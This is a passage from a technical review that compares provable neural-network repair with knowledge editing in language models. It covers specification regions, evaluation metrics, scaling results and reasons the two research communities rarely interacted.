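For text, the obvious region to repair is a box around a sentence's embeddings, the vectors that represent its tokens. If a sentence has n tokens and each vector has d numbers, the box has n × d dimensions. A proof over the box covers every small change to those numbers. But a vocabulary has finitely many tokens, so almost every point in the box corresponds to no text. The boxes Tao and Thakur used to repair BERT were probably too small to contain a second sentence.

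A larger box wouldn't solve this, because "The Space Needle is in" and "Where can visitors find the Space Needle?" have different numbers of tokens. Their embeddings therefore have different dimensions, and no single box contains both. A box could cover replacing one word with another, but words that appear in similar contexts often have similar embeddings. A box that contains both "good" and "decent" might also contain "bad", and the specification would then require the same label for opposite reviews.

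Another option is a polytope whose corners are the embeddings of chosen synonyms. A list of separate sentences would cover the same synonyms. The polytope would add only blends of their embeddings, which match no text anyone can type, and having to cover those blends could make the repair harder.

Defining the region deeper in the model, around ROME's key, avoids the problem of sentence length because the key has the same number of entries for every sentence. Liu and colleagues' similarities mean that two keys of equal length for the same fact lie about 40% to 49% of that length apart. Keys for different subjects are nearly perpendicular, so a ball with a radius of half the key's length would include typical rewordings and exclude most other subjects. But the model computes the key before it reads the words that distinguish "The Space Needle is in" from "The Space Needle opened in", so the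 ball would contain both prompts even though they need different answers.

Vectors in the model's last layers do reflect the whole question. A proof about a region of these vectors would cover a new paraphrase only if the paraphrase's vector fell inside that region. Checking this requires running the model on the paraphrase, which would reveal the model's answer anyway.

### Matching the two vocabularies

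Researchers in the two fields measure similar things under different names, and sometimes use the same name for different things.

| Repair | Knowledge editing | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Reliability, or efficacy | Some editing tests ask only whether the new answer is more probable than the old one |
| Generalization | Generalization, or generality | Repair papers report the gain in accuracy, while editing papers usually report the final score on paraphrases |
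| Drawdown | Locality, or specificity | Drawdown is a net loss of accuracy, while locality in its strict sense is the share of unrelated answers that stay the same |
| No usual counterpart | Portability | This measures whether the model can reason from the new fact |

The boundaries between repair and knowledge editing aren't firm. Sotoudeh and Thakur list "locality" among their requirements for a repair and measure it through drawdown. Tao and Thakur call PREPARED's task "provable editing". Meng and colleagues also use "drawdown" in the appendix to the ROME paper, where it means the share of previously correct unrelated facts that the edit breaks rather than a net loss.

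The first row of the table matters most when reading results. On CounterFact, a collection of false facts that Meng and colleagues created for testing editors, ROME has an efficacy of 100% on GPT-2 XL, meaning the model always gave the new answer a higher probability than the true one. A third answer could still have been more probable than either. After 10,000 successive ROME edits to GPT-J, efficacy was 50.2%, about what choosing between the two answers at random would achieve.

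The choice of unrelated inputs matters just as much. One common test, zsRE, draws its unrelated facts at random, and Meng and colleagues found that such facts barely reveal damage. CounterFact instead uses questions about similar subjects, such as other scientists in the same field. On that test, plain fine-tuning lowered the specificity of GPT-2 XL from 78.1% to 40.4%, while ROME lowered it to 75.4%. Measuring drawdown on clear digits after a repair for fog has the same weakness as testing on random facts.

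### Models, requests and hours

The next table shows some of the largest reported tests. The times come from different machines, so only large differences are meaningful.

| Method | Model | Request | Time | What holds afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL, 1.5 billion parameters | 1 fact | 2 s | One key gives one value at one layer |
| MEMIT | GPT-J, 6 billion | 10,000 facts | 7.4 h | No guarantee for any single fact |
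| AlphaEdit | Llama 3, 8 billion | 2,000 facts | similar to MEMIT | Outputs on sampled old keys stay nearly the same |
| PRoViT | ViT-L/32, 307 million | 10,000 images | 52 min | Every listed image gets the right label |
| ProGrad | Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 200 sentences | 32 min | Word attributions stay within a tolerance |
| PREPARED | BERT, 12 layers | 66 boxes | 16 min | Every point in each box gets the right label |

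Researchers have also tried editors on larger models. MEMIT also inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters, and reached an efficacy of 97.2%. *EvoEdit* (2025) reports 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in batches of 100. *Multiplicative Orthogonal Sequential Editing for Language Models* (2026) reports 4,000 successive edits in tests on models with up to 13 billion parameters.

Repair and knowledge editing have now both handled 10,000 requests, with PRoViT and MEMIT respectively. But PRoViT's linear program changes a row of weights for each label, and its images had only 20 different labels, whereas CounterFact has 749 different answers. In a model like Llama 3.1 8B, whose internal vectors have 4,096 entries, a last-layer repair covering all those answers could have about 3 million unknowns, roughly four times as many as the standard program that ran out of memory on image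 transformers. MEMIT doesn't need a linear program because its formula only requires inverting a matrix whose size doesn't depend on the number of facts.

Repair and editing also differ in how they handle requests that arrive over time. A provable repair method can keep all its earlier constraints and solve them again together with the new ones, so it never loses an earlier correction, but each new solution takes longer. An editing method needs roughly the same amount of computation for each request, but later edits can damage earlier ones.

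### How well editors work in realistic tests

Editors' high scores depend heavily on how researchers test them. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used editors to correct models' wrong answers, applying each edit to a fresh copy of the model. Earlier tests had often used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer's earlier tokens even if it would have produced different ones. They also cut the output to the length of the correct answer. Yang and colleagues removed these advantages one at a time on Llama 3 8B. In the table, each row adds one change to the row above, and FT-M is a form of fine-tuning.

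| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt from the edit, teacher forcing, fixed length | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Add task instructions to the prompt | 93.7% | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| Let the model continue from its own tokens | 80.0% | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Let a language model judge the answer, not a count of matching tokens | 75.1% | 78.3% | 70.4% |
| Let the model run until it stops by itself | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

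The largest drop comes from the last change. An edited model often gives the right answer and then repeats it or adds something false. In one example, it correctly answered "April 1st" and continued with "ends at noon on April 2nd". These failures suggest that the edit stored the answer but not where to stop. The token-by-token constraints described above could specify the stopping point for listed prompts.

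The paper's main result is an average success rate of 38.5% on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 96% in earlier tests. GRACE and WISE, two methods that add memory modules to the model, lower this average with scores of 1.2% and 21.6%. The other four average 52%.

Successive edits did far more damage. After 1,000 edits made one at a time with ROME or MEMIT, none of the three models tested answered more than 0.2% of the edited questions correctly. Yang and colleagues report an average of 9.3% for all methods except FT-M, but that figure matches their table only if FT-M is included. Without it, the average is about 3%. FT-M averaged 40.5%, but it left only 0.4% to 20% of unrelated answers intact. Editing one fact at a time is a harsh test of MEMIT, which is meant to insert facts in bulk, but no method reached 30% with batches of edits either.

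AlphaEdit works better over successive edits. In tests on medical knowledge, *Beyond Memorization* (2025) found that LoRA's accuracy fell to nearly zero after 50 to 100 edits and MEMIT's also declined rapidly, while AlphaEdit's stayed moderate. AlphaEdit remains a standard reference, and *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) uses it, along with the newer RLEdit and UltraEdit, to represent current editors.

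*Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested AlphaEdit with freely generated answers. After successive edits covering the whole zsRE test set, Llama 3.1 8B gave the new answer to 69.5% of the original questions and 55.5% of the paraphrases. It scored only 8.4% on locality and 8.6% on portability.

AlphaEdit's locality score of 8% on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B makes the damage from successive edits look worse than it is, because the unedited model scored only 15.5%. Ren and colleagues define locality as agreement with the original model, but an unedited model would then score 100%, so their figures apparently measure correct answers to unrelated questions. On that reading, the edited model answered about half as many of these questions correctly as the original did. AlphaEdit preserved mathematical reasoning after 100 edits,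 whereas ROME reduced it almost to zero.

Ren and colleagues hypothesize that edits break models because internal vectors vary greatly in some directions and hardly at all in others. A change that is negligible in a high-variation direction can be many times larger than the usual signal in a low-variation one. Larger relative changes accompanied lower reliability for ROME and MEMIT, but not clearly for AlphaEdit. This correlation is weak evidence of a cause, since damage of any kind would tend to accumulate with the number of edits.

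SCR, the best method in these tests, doesn't change the model's weights. It stores new facts as text, finds those relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. On the DeepSeek model, it answered 90% of the edited questions and 90% of their paraphrases correctly after successive edits, compared with 46% and 35% for AlphaEdit, and its score on unrelated questions stayed at 15.5%. SCR resembles the lookup table that is an alternative to point repair, but it also works when questions are reworded. Searching the store and processing a longer prompt make each answer slower, and the model can still fail to use the retrieved fact or use it incorrectly.

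## Why the two communities rarely interacted

Repair researchers have seldom tested their methods against knowledge editing methods, even though the two fields have similar aims. FORGE is a rare exception, as it includes a comparison with an adapted version of AlphaEdit.

### What repair papers cite

The table shows which editing methods six repair papers discuss. It lists *Editable Neural Networks* (Sinitsin et al., 2020) as editing work because the paper comes from machine learning and treats a correction as an "edit". MEND and SERAC are knowledge editors published in 2022.

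| Repair paper | Conference | Editing work discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur (PRDNN) | PLDI 2021, programming languages | *Editable Neural Networks* |
| Fu and Li (REASSURE) | ICLR 2022, machine learning | *Editable Neural Networks* |
| Tao and colleagues (APRNN) | PLDI 2023, programming languages | *Editable Neural Networks*, MEND, SERAC |
| Tao and Thakur (PREPARED) | NeurIPS 2024, machine learning | None |
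| Ma and colleagues (ProRepair) | CCS 2025, computer security | None in its review of earlier methods |
| You and colleagues (comparison of 16 methods) | ICSE 2026, software engineering | *Editable Neural Networks* |

ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit don't appear in the table. The first two papers were finished before ROME and MEMIT came out in 2022, but timing doesn't explain the omission from the last two. *Editable Neural Networks* is the only editing method among the 36 that You and colleagues collected.

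Ignorance of knowledge editing isn't a good explanation either, at least for PREPARED. Tao and Thakur, who wrote it, had both co-written the APRNN paper, which describes the knowledge editors MEND and SERAC. PREPARED appeared a year later, and none of its 50 references is to a knowledge editor.

These citations are all from repair papers to editing papers, so they show what repair researchers took from editing but not how much attention editing researchers paid to repair.

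### The contacts that did occur

*Editable Neural Networks* had the most influence on repair research. Its method trains a network so that a few steps of gradient descent can later correct it without much damage. During training, the program repeatedly simulates an edit by taking an input and a desired label and running a few steps of gradient descent until the network gives that label. It then adjusts the original weights to reduce the sum of the network's ordinary error, the error that remains on the edited input, and the change in predictions on other inputs.

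Sotoudeh and Thakur took their fine-tuning baseline from this work and tested PRDNN on the same collection of misleading photographs that Sinitsin and colleagues had used. But they ran only the gradient descent, without the special training meant to make it work well. They explain that the method reduces to plain fine-tuning when the original training data are unavailable, which is the situation PRDNN was designed for. The choice is fair for that situation, but the experiment didn't compare provable repair with editable training itself.

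Fu and Li compared the theoretical guarantees of five approaches, including the one from *Editable Neural Networks*, on seven properties. They credited that approach with only one, that the repaired network stays continuous and piecewise linear. A ReLU network keeps that property after any change to its weights.

Tao and colleagues engaged most with the newer editors. They describe MEND as a method that trains auxiliary networks to compute changes to the original weights, and SERAC as one that leaves the weights alone, stores the corrections and uses trained networks to adjust the final output. They class both as "heuristic DNN repair", meaning repair without a guarantee, and point out that neither can handle a polytope. Their experiments compare APRNN with PRDNN, REASSURE and lookup tables, but not with either editor.

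In 2024 the same group, at the University of California, Davis, began using the term "provable editing". Their paper's references suggest that this was not a move towards the other field, although it looks like one. Tao and Thakur use "editing" as the wider term because their method can enforce a property during training as well as repair a finished network. They also call APRNN an editing approach, although its own paper calls it a repair method.

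### Different faults and different standards

No paper in the table explains why it leaves out most knowledge editors, so any explanation is partly inference. The best-supported one is that the two fields define success differently. Sotoudeh and Thakur, Fu and Li, and Tao and colleagues all object that the editing methods they discuss provide no guarantees. If a paper's main claim is a proof, a method without one can seem irrelevant even if it scores well.

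A demand for proof can't be the whole explanation, because repair researchers readily test other kinds of methods that offer no proof. Fine-tuning is a standard baseline. Tao and Thakur ran a verifier after several training methods that lack proofs so that they could compare these methods with PREPARED. Most of the sixteen methods in the study by You and colleagues also offer no proof, so a demand for proof doesn't explain why that study includes no recent editors.

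The kind of fault probably matters too, since repair papers deal mostly with unsafe advice and misclassified images, while editing papers deal mostly with facts in language models. Citations between the two fields fit this explanation fairly well. *Editable Neural Networks*, the editing paper that repair researchers cite most, corrected misclassified photographs, as PRDNN did. The repair papers that cite it do not cite ROME or MEMIT, which edit facts in language models.

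However, the two communities' definitions are more alike than their examples. An outdated answer from a language model is a wrong prediction, so ROME seems to count as "model fixing" in the broad sense used by You and colleagues. They say the AI community develops new training algorithms and architectures, whereas software engineers diagnose root causes and fix the faulty elements. That distinction doesn't fit ROME, which grew out of experiments to locate a fact inside the model and changes only the layer it selects.

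### Model size, venues and words

Model size was a barrier at first. The GPT-2 model that ROME edited has roughly 2,000 times as many parameters as the image classifier that Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired. Model size also limits verifiers. According to Ma and colleagues, verifiers that always reach an answer can handle networks with hundreds of neurons, and those that may fail to reach one can handle about 100,000. The GPT-2 model has 48 layers with 6,400 feed-forward neurons each, or about 307,000 neurons for every token it processes.

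Network size explains less of the separation between the two communities after 2024. Provable repair methods such as PREPARED and ProGrad now work on transformers, including language models with more than a billion parameters, by changing only the last layers.

Separate conferences may also have kept researchers apart. You et al. report that 26 of the 36 methods they surveyed (72%) came from software engineering or formal methods venues. That share partly reflects how they searched, because they looked for papers written from a software engineering perspective and used search terms such as "repair", "debug" and "fix". A search for "edit" would have produced a different list, so the figure applies to the literature they set out to study, not to all research on correcting networks.

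Publishing at the same conference doesn't guarantee interaction either. REASSURE and MEND both appeared at ICLR in 2022, so neither was likely to build on the other. PREPARED had "editing" in its title and appeared at a leading machine-learning conference, but it cited no knowledge-editing method. Venues and vocabulary affect which papers researchers come across, but they seem to matter less here than what researchers want a method to prove.

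### Few users to demand a comparison

A company that maintained both image classifiers and language models would have a practical reason to compare the two families of methods, but few such companies use repair. You et al. report, based on their group's earlier interviews with developers, that industry has not adopted repair methods. In their conclusion, they say more mildly that many of the methods are underused. The 22 interviews can't show that nobody uses these methods, but they do suggest why developers are reluctant to.

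The developers were mainly concerned about whether they could trust the published results and whether a repair would damage other properties of a network, such as fairness. The group then set out to test both concerns in its own study.

Provable repair mainly offers a proof that listed errors are gone, which is not what either concern is about. A proof could help with the second concern if the specification also covered behaviour that must stay the same, but someone would have to write that behaviour down.

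The advice You and colleagues draw from their tests also gives companies little reason to adopt specialised repair tools for large networks. They recommend fine-tuning methods such as FSGMix and DeepRepair, and suggest verification-based methods such as REASSURE for tasks that require rigorous safety checks. They also call for methods that work on language models and agents, but do not discuss the knowledge editors that already change language models.

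The finding is about repair methods, so we can't infer from it whether companies use knowledge editors. We also can't conclude that wider use would have brought the fields together, although shared users would at least have given researchers a common set of problems.

### Was the separation a mistake?

There is a good case that the separation was reasonable. Researchers in either field would have learned little from a direct comparison in 2021. PRDNN couldn't have repaired a large language model, and an editor that inserts facts can't prove that an aircraft network is safe throughout an input region. Specialising let repair researchers work on problems with specifications exact enough for a proof to be meaningful. Adapting a method from the other field can also be slow and inconclusive, as it was in the tests of Editable Training, where runs were long and networks collapsed.

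The separation led to some duplicated work. Fu and Li measured how far each repair moved a network's output probabilities on ordinary images, because accuracy can hide such changes. In their test on 50 ImageNet photographs, retraining and REASSURE left accuracy within one percentage point of each other, but the average change in output (maximum 1) was 0.50 for retraining and only 0.008 for REASSURE. *Editable Neural Networks* had already included a penalty for changed predictions in its training objective. This kind of duplication probably wasted little effort, since the idea is a natural one.

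The overlap between ROME and ProRepair, published three years apart, is more striking. Both first look for internal values that make the later layers give the wanted output, then change earlier weights to produce those values. ProRepair presents repairing the early layers as a new perspective, which it is compared with earlier provable repair methods.

ProRepair has a proven margin around its target but lacks ROME's formula for limiting the disturbance to other stored information, and ROME has no such margin. A combined method could look for a proven box around ROME's target and use ROME's formula to move the key's output into it. This method would be harder to build for a language model than for an image classifier, because the later layers contain attention and the available bounds on attention are loose.

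The choice of baselines may have suffered more. Tao and colleagues compared APRNN with a lookup table that matches only exact copies of its stored inputs. SERAC would have been a much stronger baseline because it can apply its stored corrections to new inputs. Without that comparison, we can't tell how much of APRNN's advantage came from changing the weights and how much came from the weakness of the baseline.

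Researchers also never tried the easy experiment of replacing DL2 with MEND in the test on the BERT text classifier. That test used verifier-guided loops, which Tao and Thakur built as rivals to PREPARED. In these loops, the verifier supplies the guarantee, so the method that changes the network doesn't need one of its own. MEND might have done no better than DL2, but the experiment would have shown whether an existing editor could produce a provable repair.

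For generated text, such a loop would still need a property that a verifier can check. Tao and Thakur mention two ways to get one: using a simpler property in place of one that is hard to define, and learning safety specifications from data. Both require knowledge of how language models behave and what verifiers can prove.
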